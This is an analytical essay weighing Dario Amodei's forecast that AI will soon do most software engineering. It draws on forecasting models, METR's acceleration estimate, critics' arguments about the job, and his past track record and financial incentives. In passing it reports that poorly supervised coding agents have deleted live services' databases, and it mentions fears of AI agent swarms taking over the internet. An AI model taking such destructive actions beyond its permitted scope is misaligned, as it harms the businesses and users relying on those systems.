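| 20 January, Davos | Most, maybe all, of software engineers' work | 6 to 12 months | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| January, essay | Build the next generation of AI on its own | Perhaps only 1 to 2 years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| February, Patel interview | End-to-end coding | 1 to 2 years | February 2027 to February 2028 |
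| February, Patel interview | Match a "country of geniuses" | 1 to 2, maybe 3 years (about 50/50) | February 2027 to February 2029 |

The midpoint of his forecast for engineering work was October 2026 when he spoke at Davos and August 2027 when he spoke to Patel in February, so it seems to have slipped by about ten months in a few weeks. But in February he was talking about how confident he was, not just giving his best guess, and he didn't say he had changed his mind.

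In July, just before the forecast window opened, Madhyamam (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper in India, reported a warning from Amodei under a headline that translates as "Coding will disappear first, then software engineering too". The order matches his five steps, and the headline sets no deadline. The word "disappear" may not reflect what he said, since other headlines distorted his Davos remarks.

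By the autumn, he was writing about the speed of AI progress as a danger. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He published the essay on 12 September, according to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*. The essay also uses the phrase "6–12 months", but for how soon he feared a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, not for when AI would do software engineers' work. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "everything is happening faster" and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement.

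February's "one or two years" therefore seems to be Amodei's most recent estimate for end-to-end coding. He pushed the deadline back once, early on, and has neither repeated nor withdrawn the forecast he made at Davos. His comments since then on the pace of progress suggest an earlier date, but he is now also asking governments to slow down the loop that he expected to make end-to-end coding possible.

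### Others who expect it soon

Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, predicted on a podcast in February that the title "software engineer" would "start to go away" by the end of 2026 and that "builder" would replace it (Munis, 2026, *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*). He also predicted that many other companies would have Claude write all their code by then. He said engineers still had to understand the underlying principles, but that this wouldn't matter in a year or two.

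Cherny's forecast differs from Amodei's because it concerns a job title, which a company can drop without AI doing any more of the work. He was mostly describing occupations merging. Everyone on his team writes software, including the finance person, while he spends more of his time talking to users and working out what to build. He seems to have handed the coding over to AI but kept much of an engineer's job.

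The AI Futures Project has no product to sell, and its forecasts have moved much closer to Amodei's. In August, Eli Lifland and colleagues published new dates for the Automated Coder, their milestone for fully automating coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030, all on the assumption that companies go as fast as they technically can. Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave about a 10% chance that it would arrive by January 2027, when Amodei's forecast period ends.

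Their simplest model shows how demanding his date is. It takes the speed-up that AI gives to engineers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 in August, a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. At that rate, the Automated Coder would arrive after 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, in May 2028. For it to arrive by 20 January 2027, the doubling time would have to be about five weeks.

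In November the group concluded that progress was much faster than its models had allowed for. The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI.

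Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%. They stress that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, presumably because researchers also have to wait for computing power, and AI does little to shorten that wait. The speedup is also far above the 15–20% that Amodei had estimated in February, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

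Most of the group's simple projections now put a superhuman AI researcher in the second half of 2027, and one puts it in mid-2028. When the group adjusted its main model to match the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027, just after Amodei's deadline. The date moved later when the group also assumed that the speed-up in May was smaller, at 1.2. An AI that can replace the best human researchers should also be able to do most of a software engineer's work, so the update makes it look much more plausible than it did in August that Amodei's forecast will miss only narrowly.

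METR's estimate is weaker support for the forecast than it first appears. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where Amodei's argument was always strongest.

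## The case that code will be automated but the job will not

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is taking over the writing of code, but they expect software engineers to stay in demand. Narayanan leads a team at Princeton University that studies how to evaluate AI agents. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, though people often take "normal" to mean minor. The essay argues against treating AI as something like a separate species.

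They turned to software in June 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, draw on layoff and hiring data, but their main argument is about what the job consists of. It has three premises:

1. When AI writes the code, engineers still have to decide what to build, understand the system and the business, and answer for what they release.
2. Better models won't take over this remaining work by themselves.
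3. As software gets cheaper to make, people will want much more of it, and making it will still take engineers.

They conclude that AI won't cause mass layoffs of engineers, however capable it becomes. That contradicts the last of Amodei's five steps, a 90% fall in demand for engineers, which he expects but has never put a date on. His Davos forecast, by contrast, fails only if the work that stays with people is a large part of what engineers do.

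### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a sandwich. The top layer is deciding, which covers framing the problem, specifying what the software should do, and planning. The middle is executing, where engineers design and write the program. The bottom layer is delivering, which includes testing, checking, fitting the new code into the rest of the system, and maintaining it. An engineer may switch between all three in an afternoon, and all three require understanding the system.

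They think AI has already squeezed most of the middle layer, with modest results because writing code never took most of an engineer's time. They cite a 2019 paper that reviewed earlier studies and found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. They also cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which coding agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

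Amdahl's law gives a check on those two results. If eight times as many lines meant that coding went eight times as fast, a 30% gain in output would imply that coding had been about 26% of the work, which is well inside the range from the 2019 paper. The check is crude because agents may write longer code than people do, releases vary in size, and some teams release on a fixed schedule regardless of how much they have finished. Still, the numbers are consistent with people remaining the bottleneck before and after the coding.

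If so, making the middle layer instant and perfect would change little. Fred Brooks made a similar argument 40 years ago in his essay "No Silver Bullet". He separated the accidental difficulty of software, such as clumsy programming languages, from the essential difficulty of specifying exactly what a program should do. Better tools remove only the accidental part, so he didn't expect any of them to make programmers ten times as productive.

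The trouble with the sandwich is that AI also does some of the work in the outer layers. Testing counts as delivery, and coding agents test their own changes. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a prominent blog about AI, in support, and he recommended their essay in June. But Willison (2026) wrote that AI also helps him to decide and to verify. He thinks "deep human understanding" of the problems, and of the solutions the agents build, remains his own.

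### Judgment about what to build

Narayanan and Kapoor say deciding is hard to automate because it means weighing users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. They expect AI to take over more of these decisions as it improves. But they argue that once every company can hand a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives anyone an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions. They see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex.

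That is a good argument that the job will survive, but it is a poor objection to Amodei's forecast, because his fourth step covers only the tasks engineers do today. Even the conclusion about the job depends on people staying better than AI at the harder decisions.

Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, questions that assumption. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how the company gives people harder work as they gain experience. A new engineer might fix a broken export button. A more experienced one finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. Favaro and Clark write that Claude can now work out for itself how to reach a goal but is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

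They suspect this won't last. "Research taste", the ability to tell which problems matter and which results to trust, may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires. They compare it to explaining why a joke is funny, which models once couldn't do, and they cite Anthropic's early measurements of Claude's judgment. They also acknowledge that they could be wrong, since more computing power and data may not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

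theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, is less cautious. This pseudonymous writer has yet to hear any reason why AI couldn't learn a given human task, including managing other AIs, and proposes a method: pay enough people to record themselves doing the task, then train the next model on the recordings. For product decisions, the difficulty is that a recording doesn't show who was right. It might show a manager cancelling a feature, but the company may not learn for a year whether that was wise, if it ever does. A model trained this way would learn to decide as managers do. That might be enough, since companies already pay for it.

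The programmer Alexandru Nedelcu also bases an objection on slow feedback, and it applies directly to Amodei's argument about training on checkable tasks. In *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You* (2026), he says nobody has a good measure of whether a program's overall design, or architecture, will be easy to change later. Bad design takes months or years to show. Experts can often spot it early, but they learned how by working long hours on failures in live systems and swearing not to repeat their mistakes.

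If Nedelcu is right, a test that runs in minutes can't reward a model for good architecture. That makes the skill harder to train, though perhaps not impossible. Many old projects have years of records, including records of failures, and a company could use these to score a model's design choices against what happened later. People also learn from slow feedback, and each person sees far fewer projects than these records cover.

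Narayanan and Kapoor don't answer Anthropic's report in their essay, but Narayanan gave what is probably their answer in a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that people should take AI that improves itself seriously, but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Before an invention affects the economy, people have to turn it into products and reorganise their work around them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in November that how fast people and organisations change would limit the pace more than progress in capabilities would.

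So they could accept that Claude will acquire good judgment and still ask how soon companies would let it use that judgment. This argument works well for a hospital or a food company, but less well for Anthropic, where slow adoption explains little. Narayanan also makes a large exception, saying his account holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity. His example is AI that improves itself, which Favaro and Clark think may be coming.

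### Knowing the organisation

Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, uses the example of a small request, adding a button. In a large organisation, he writes, an engineer first has to find out which service the button belongs to, whether there is already an interface it should use, what security rules apply, which team owns that area, what other systems the change will affect, why nobody has done it before, and what the business is trying to achieve. Very few of these questions are about writing code, which is why he thinks a model that feels magical on a weekend project can be merely helpful at work.

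A model could answer many of them, though, if the company let it read everything. The code shows which service does what and which systems depend on it, and security rules are usually written down. It is harder to learn why nobody has added the button before. Perhaps a director rejected it in a meeting three years ago, and only two people remember.

Willison's claim is harder to answer because it is about what the person directing the agents has to know. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (2026), he estimates that about 95% of the code he produces is code he didn't type. Yet he says using the agents well takes "every inch of my 25 years of experience", and that running four at once leaves him worn out by 11 a.m. Another developer, Warne, reports writing much less code since starting to use Claude Code and spending more time understanding and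 testing its output. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents in which the most common request was for help understanding existing code (19%), ahead of writing new code (13%). The developers had volunteered, so they may not be typical.

This effort counts against the Davos forecast for as long as it lasts. If supervising agents fills an engineer's morning, AI isn't doing 90% of the work. But people need to understand the code this well only while they have to catch the agents' mistakes or answer for the result, and better models would make fewer mistakes.

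### Answering for the result

Anyone can get a model to produce a thousand lines of code, so Willison (2025) thinks an engineer's value now lies in supplying evidence that the code works. He also wrote in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* that "a computer can never be held accountable." In July 2026, he applied this to the "directly responsible individual", a term that apparently began at Apple for the person ultimately accountable for a project, and said he doesn't think an agent should ever have that role.

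Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that a person has to be accountable because nobody can fine an AI or send it to prison, and "You cannot be responsible for what you don't understand." He exempts personal tools, prototypes and throwaway scripts, where mistakes do little harm. But he argues that most companies that pay engineers are in fields such as healthcare, finance and aviation, where a mistake can lose money or kill people. He adds that maintenance, reliability and security make up most of the cost of software, and cheaper code doesn't remove them.

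Fenton thinks software engineers are becoming more like structural engineers, who check the welder's work rather than weld, and sign off that the building will stand. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them to crane operators, who control a machine that does the lifting.

Models will not become punishable however much they improve, so the premise that capability isn't enough looks secure on this point. But the need for an accountable person guarantees very little work. One person can sign off a great deal of software, and how long that takes depends on how much of it they feel they have to check.

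Engineers are already checking AI's code less. Willison used to distinguish firmly between "vibe coding", which means accepting AI's code without reading it, and the careful practice he calls agentic engineering. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits that the two have started to converge in his own work. He no longer reads every line, even for systems that other people rely on.

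Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, thinks people in all industries will stop reading most code line by line once they have another sound reason to trust it. He helps build a coding tool and says he isn't neutral. He expects the speed of the change to depend on how hard it is to check code that nobody has read and to undo failures that the checks miss. He thinks a person will still be responsible for the decision to release each change. He notes that even at Anthropic, the AI that reviews nearly every pull request can't approve one.

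Osmani also thinks catching bugs is a smaller part of code review than people assume. He cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which 14% of 570 review comments were about defects. The rest served purposes such as teaching colleagues, sharing background and suggesting better approaches. An AI reviewer that finds every bug would not serve those purposes, although a team that no longer writes code may need some of them less.

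In *The last reader*, Ward (2026) imagines a senior engineer who, on a Friday afternoon, has one pull request left to review before the company stops having people read its code. The tests pass, but the engineer can't follow the code. After the weekend, the engineer will have the same title and pay but completely different work. Although the engineer is still employed, Amodei could fairly count such an outcome as a success for his forecast.

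Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why people will stay accountable. The first is that today's AI is too unreliable for a team to release important software without fully testing and understanding it. Better models could change that, and this reason is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere in the essay that capability limits aren't what has protected the outer layers. The second is that even if AI becomes reliable, society can choose to keep people in charge through norms, law and policy. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) likewise treats full automation as one of several directions the technology could take. The "won't" in the June essay's title is therefore partly a prediction about what voters, courts and companies will choose.

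Companies might still supervise agents too little because supervision is expensive. Poorly supervised agents have already deleted the databases of live services. Narayanan and Kapoor think that such stories spread because they are unusual, and that they teach other engineers to be careful. They may be right, but they acknowledge that nobody has good data on how common careless use is.

### Whether cheaper software means more engineers

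When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and how much more determines whether the people who make it end up with more work. Economists measure this change in demand by price elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, and with an elasticity of 0 they buy the same amount as before.

Suppose AI cuts the engineers' time in each piece of software by a factor of k, the price falls by the same factor, and the elasticity is e. People then buy k^e times as much software, and each piece takes 1/k of the time, so:

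engineers' hours, compared with before = k^(e − 1)

| Price elasticity | Hours if each product takes half the time | Hours if it takes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

If AI does 90% of the work on each product, demand for engineers falls by 90% only if customers buy no more software than before. If the price elasticity of demand for software were 0.5, AI would have to do 99% of the work to reduce demand for engineers by that much.

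Narayanan and Kapoor believe demand for software is highly elastic. Programming tools have improved for 70 years, and the number of programmers in the United States has grown from almost none to millions. Farming jobs declined as tools improved because people can eat only so much, whereas the world's output of software has grown a millionfold. A modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. Adventures in Nodeland, a developer's blog, anticipates new customers among restaurants, shops and tradespeople who could never afford custom software. A local developer would serve them as "the plumber for software".

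A footnote to Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay contains some evidence against them. In the part of the GitHub study that covered mobile apps, developers published more apps, but people didn't use the resulting apps any more than before. They reply that apps compete for a fixed amount of attention, while businesses still have many processes that software could take over. This seems reasonable, but the study doesn't test it.

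Their case also depends on people remaining necessary for each new piece of software. Economists call this a low elasticity of substitution, meaning that AI can't easily replace engineers. If AI could do the whole job, the extra demand created by cheaper software would increase spending on AI without creating more work for people.

The extra work might also go to people in other occupations, such as lawyers who build their own legal software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it won't. They point out that FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL each raised hopes that ordinary people would soon write programs, which never happened because the barrier was judgment. But those languages still required exact instructions, while a coding agent accepts a request in plain English. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the distinction between engineers and others may turn out to be semantic.

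### A failure at night

Imagine the bank whose app showed some payments twice releases an update one evening. At two in the morning, the app starts charging people twice, and an alarm goes off.

AI can probably find the cause. Anthropic's report describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and a person would have needed two to three days. However, the fault suited this method because Claude could reproduce it and immediately see whether each change helped. At the bank, the alarm itself could start the agent.

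Someone then has to decide what to do. Withdrawing the update would stop the double charges but also remove a security fix. Switching off payments until morning would protect the accounts, but customers couldn't pay for a taxi home. Patching the live system would be quickest, but a faulty patch could corrupt the bank's records. A model can describe these risks and might weigh them as well as a tired engineer would.

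Waiting for a person can also harm customers. If the app is overcharging 40 customers a minute and an engineer needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the problem, another 600 people pay twice. The bank therefore has good reason to let an agent withdraw an update on its own, since staff can restore it in the morning. The exception is when the bank thinks the security hole that the update fixes is too dangerous to leave open for even a few hours. The bank has much less reason to let an agent rewrite customers' account records. How much it lets agents do alone depends on how well they have performed so far, and it can change those limits at any time.

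When code written by an LLM fails, customers want refunds and the regulator wants an explanation. *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026) considers who could be held responsible. Nobody can hold the model to account. Its maker will say it never intended the system to be used without human supervision. The manager will blame the engineer, whose job was to understand the technology.

That engineer may have approved the update without reading it. Anthropic quotes one of its employees describing days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The bank needs someone on call who knows what has changed in the software. That is a real job and hard to automate, but one such engineer might cover software that once took fifty people to write. The bank could also decide to make a manager with no engineering training responsible for the app, as managers already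 are for machinery they couldn't repair.

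## The case against trusting the forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute Amodei's prediction about engineers, while other critics question whether he should be trusted. Much of the support for the Davos forecast is his own account of what his engineers tell him and how much faster they work. Outsiders can check very little of that account, so his forecasting record matters. The best guide to that record is his March 2025 forecast of how much code AI would write, because it concerned the same kind of work and its deadlines have passed.

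### The forecast of March 2025

Amodei made the forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, in an interview published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Michael Froman, the council's president, asked whether AI would help people do more or leave everyone idle on a universal basic income. Amodei expected a complicated mix and gave coding as an example. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said it might be writing "essentially all" of it within a year.

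He immediately added that "the programmer still needs to specify" what the app should do, its overall design, how it works with other people's code and whether it is secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as they had to supply these pieces, but said that eventually "all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems". He gave no date for that in March 2025. He more or less gave one at Davos ten months later, because AI can't do most of an engineer's work without taking over several of those tasks.

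The first part of the forecast was due between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Froman had asked about jobs in general, which suggests Amodei meant all professional programming, but he introduced his answer with "what we are finding", which suggests he meant programming at Anthropic. He also didn't say whether a script that someone runs once and deletes counts as code.

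### How Amodei scored himself

In September 2025, as the six months ran out, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", according to Redwood Research. He added that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. But 70%, the low end of his range, would be a clear miss, and that is a better reason to doubt the forecast than the absence of firings.

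He went further in October, in a conversation with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. He said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. Benioff asked whether he meant that the model was writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

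The correction wasn't widely reported. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) gave the 90% as a figure for the whole company and said that Amodei had confirmed his prediction. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* did much the same, but also quoted him as saying that a company in this position usually needs "just as many software engineers", and perhaps more.

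The magazine also reported him as saying that teams were roughly ten times as productive, but this is a paraphrase and may misrepresent what he said. The tenfold figure doesn't strictly contradict the 15% to 20% speed-up he described to Patel four months later, which was probably for the whole company. Still, anyone who had heard only the tenfold figure would have greatly overestimated how much AI was helping Anthropic.

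### Redwood Research's verdict

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to settle the matter that October. He judged the forecast by Anthropic alone and counted merged code. He left out code that models produce during training, and probably also scripts that nobody merges. He included code that people wouldn't have bothered to write without AI, provided it was the sort of thing employees do. That was generous to Amodei, because AI makes such code very easy to produce.

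By this measure, Greenblatt thought AI was writing about 50% of Anthropic's code. It had reached roughly 90% on a minority of teams. If every useful line counted, including scripts run only once, he thought the share would probably be closer to 90% than to 50%, though hard to measure.

Greenblatt had thin evidence for his 50% estimate. He relied on Amodei's public statements, private conversations with Anthropic employees, and another employee's remark at a conference, The Curve, that the 90% figure was right. He came to think that remark was "straightforwardly false". The estimate therefore depends largely on conversations that nobody else can check. Greenblatt presented it as his current understanding and asked Anthropic to publish a proper figure.

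He also estimated how wrong the forecast was. He took "three to six months" to mean a best guess of about four and a half months, with a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six. He expected it to take 9 to 15 months instead, until sometime between December 2025 and June 2026. On that basis, he guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit.

A bit is a unit for comparing forecasts. One bit means that the actual result was twice as likely according to one forecaster as according to the other:

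bits = log₂(probability Greenblatt gave the result / probability Amodei gave it)

If Amodei gave a 65% chance of success within six months, he gave a 35% chance of failure. Greenblatt would have had to put the chance of failure at 70%, twice as high, to gain one bit on him from that alone. A one-bit lead means that someone who had considered the two equally good forecasters should now favour Greenblatt by about two to one. That is a fairly mild penalty, and it wouldn't justify ignoring Amodei's next forecast.

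Amodei's later comments troubled Greenblatt more. He accepted that people often misinterpret Amodei, and that a careful listener could have worked out roughly what was true from the exchange with Benioff. But Amodei had called the forecast "absolutely true" and never clearly withdrew the claim, and Greenblatt didn't blame journalists for printing it. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, especially when Amodei has something to gain. He still believed precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, because the company has more ways of catching errors in them.

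Amodei's forecast at Davos and his remark that some of his engineers no longer write code were both off-the-cuff answers. By Greenblatt's rule, neither should carry much weight until Anthropic publishes something more exact.

### Why other people reached other verdicts

Most of the other verdicts on the March 2025 forecast differ because people counted different code. In September 2025, The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* judged it by all code everywhere. The reporters asked Claude, which gave the forecast an F and called it "wildly off the mark". Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI was generating about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached working products. A chatbot's reading of some surveys is weak evidence, however. A start-up founder told the reporters that 90% might be right for the parts of a website that users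 see, but that the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

Other sources suggest that the industry as a whole was far from having AI write 90% of its code. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, according to Fortune. Another article from September 2025, *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said*, described the result as "Not even close", but it exaggerated the forecast by giving three months instead of twelve for AI to write essentially all code.

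John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, was much kinder. He had put the forecast in his calendar for its anniversary, expecting to laugh at it. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), dated 13 March, he wrote that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but was wrong only in being "too facile". Gruber thought AI might well be generating 90% or more of the lines of code written that day. He thought Amodei had missed the reason, which was that people were using AI to make apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written. Programmers might be writing as much code as a year earlier, with AI writing ten times as much on top.

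Gruber offered no figures, and he was judging the 90% prediction six months after its deadline. His explanation also makes the 90% less impressive. Suppose a company's engineers write 1,000 lines a week, and then coding agents add 9,000 lines of tests, charts and small tools that the company used to do without. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineers write as much as before. A reader of Redwood Research's analysis made the same objection, pointing out that the total amount of code isn't fixed. Another reader reported an Anthropic employee's comment that "most of the work happens in the remaining 10%".

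When Patel raised the subject in February 2026, Amodei defended the forecast by saying it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. That test is too easy, because the forecast already met it at about the time he made it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said about a quarter of the companies in Y Combinator's Winter 2025 group had AI write at least 95% of their code.

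His claim about Anthropic is more serious because it looks wrong. In June 2026, four months after he spoke to Patel, Anthropic said that Claude wrote 80% of its merged code (The Statesman, *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*). Amodei may have been counting code that nobody merges, or thinking of the teams that use Claude most. But he didn't say so, although Greenblatt had explained the difference four months earlier.

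On the most sensible measure, the forecast missed its deadline by at least nine months. That is a long delay for a forecast of three to six months, but Amodei was much closer than people who thought the idea absurd. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has predicted that AI will generate 95% of all code within five years, and AI was generating about 30% of Microsoft's code a month after Amodei's forecast.

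### What Anthropic stands to gain

Amodei sells the product, which gives his critics an obvious explanation for his optimism. "We do everything we can to promote it," he told Patel about Claude Code. An executive who believes AI will do engineers' work within a year has a good reason to buy a coding agent now and get staff used to it.

Investors also have a reason to care about the forecast, because by the autumn it was very nearly the same as Anthropic's pitch to them. Anthropic filed a confidential draft for its share sale in June 2026, about five months after Davos (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic's S-1*). The public version, filed in October, described a future in which millions of autonomous AI collaborators handle assignments lasting weeks (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if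 it doesn't get AI to build better AI. Amodei's Davos forecast was a step in the same argument.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 November that it expected to sell shares at $70 to $78. It sold them at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). That is about 22 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Investors pay that much only if they expect much more growth, and AI that does engineers' work would be one of the most likely sources of it.

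Even Amodei's warnings can look like salesmanship. Some critics call them "doom marketing", meaning that talk of danger makes the product sound powerful. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) includes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, among these critics. Huang called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous". He has his own reasons for wanting the public to stay calm about AI, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need.

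### How much the interest should count

A financial interest is a good reason to check what someone says, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will be doing most of an engineer's work by January 2027. If Amodei would have predicted this whether or not it was going to happen, his prediction is not evidence either way, and they should stay at 30% rather than drop to 10% because he owns shares.

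If he is at all sensitive to the facts, they should move up. Say he would make the prediction 90% of the time if it were going to come true, and 60% of the time if it weren't:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

The forecast then raises their estimate from 30% to 39%. These percentages are invented, but the estimate would fall only if a salesman made the forecast more often when it was false than when it was true, which would be strange.

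Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which has no coding tool to sell. She published her forecasts for 2026 six days before Amodei spoke at Davos. At the time, the best model on METR's tests could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person about five hours. Cotra's best guess was that this would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March, a newer Claude model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She warned against taking the 12 hours literally, since the margin of error ran from 5.3 hours to 66. Still, a careful forecaster without Amodei's commercial interest had underestimated AI progress, which is the opposite of his mistake.

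METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace of AI development. This also supports Amodei's claims about how fast AI is developing, but not his forecast about software engineers. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with his calls to slow down.

Those appeals are hard to explain as pure sales talk. In September he argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). But a slowdown that applies to every company would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone, and the warning also advertises how fast its models are improving.

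I think Amodei's conflict of interest matters most where he is the only source. Outsiders can't easily contradict him when he says that Anthropic's productivity gains are "really unambiguous", and his record on the 90% figure suggests that he rounds up. Anyone can examine his argument about training AI on tasks that a computer can check, so it doesn't depend on his honesty.

### Verdicts on the Davos forecast

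Hardly anyone seems to have graded the Davos forecast since its window opened in July 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that uses AI models to check its grades, marked Amodei's March 2025 forecast "Missed" in its September edition. The Davos forecast wasn't among the 11 predictions it was tracking. Critics may be waiting for the window to close on 20 January 2027.

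In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast is larger than the one about software engineers and falls due at about the same time. Greenblatt was already sceptical of it, for reasons explained in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He feared that if the forecast turned out to be wrong, Anthropic would admit the error late instead of revising the date during 2026. In February 2026, Amodei gave Patel a later range but didn't say that it replaced the earlier date.

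The March 2025 forecast also gives a rough idea of how late the Davos one might be. Greenblatt put Amodei's best guess for AI writing 90% of code at four and a half months, but after 15 months, more than three times as long, Anthropic was at 80%. If the middle of the Davos range, nine months, is too short by the same factor, AI will be doing most of engineers' work no earlier than July 2028. One earlier forecast is very little to go on, and AI development has sped up since then, so the delay could well be shorter, though it would have to be much shorter for Amodei to be right by January 2027.

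## How developers, executives and investors responded

Most people who responded to Amodei's Davos forecast talked about engineers' jobs, although his statement was about their work. Many had probably seen it in headlines about AI replacing engineers. The responses are therefore little evidence of whether he was right, but surveys of developers do show how much they were using AI in their work by the start of the forecast period.

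### First reactions

The day after the session, Small quoted two unnamed social media users. One wrote, "Software Engineering Will Be Automatable in 12 Months. Yeah, we're cooked," in response to the headline version of the forecast, in which the outcome is certain and the job ends. The other stayed much closer to what Amodei said, keeping his "most, maybe all" and "end-to-end", but changed his "might" to "will be able to". That user concluded that engineers would turn into editors.

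Even the second user understated the forecast. If AI did the work end to end, it would do most of the editing too.

People reacted to different versions of the forecast, depending on where they had read it. Moguldom's *AI could do ‘most, maybe all’ coding within 6–12 months* quoted Amodei's full sentence, including "I don't know", under a headline that mentioned only coding. American Bazaar reported that AI could take over "most routine software coding work", a milder claim that many programmers would already have accepted.

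In February, a blog post by Matt Shumer, a software developer, spread widely in the technology industry. Shumer argued that the latest models amounted to a second generation of AI, that everything had changed since the autumn, and that change would now come much faster. His post was closer to Amodei's argument about the pace of progress than any of the first day's posts.

### What developers told the surveys

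Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries for its 2026 survey, and 14,304 of the respondents answered a question about how much they trust the output from AI tools or agents in their workflow.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
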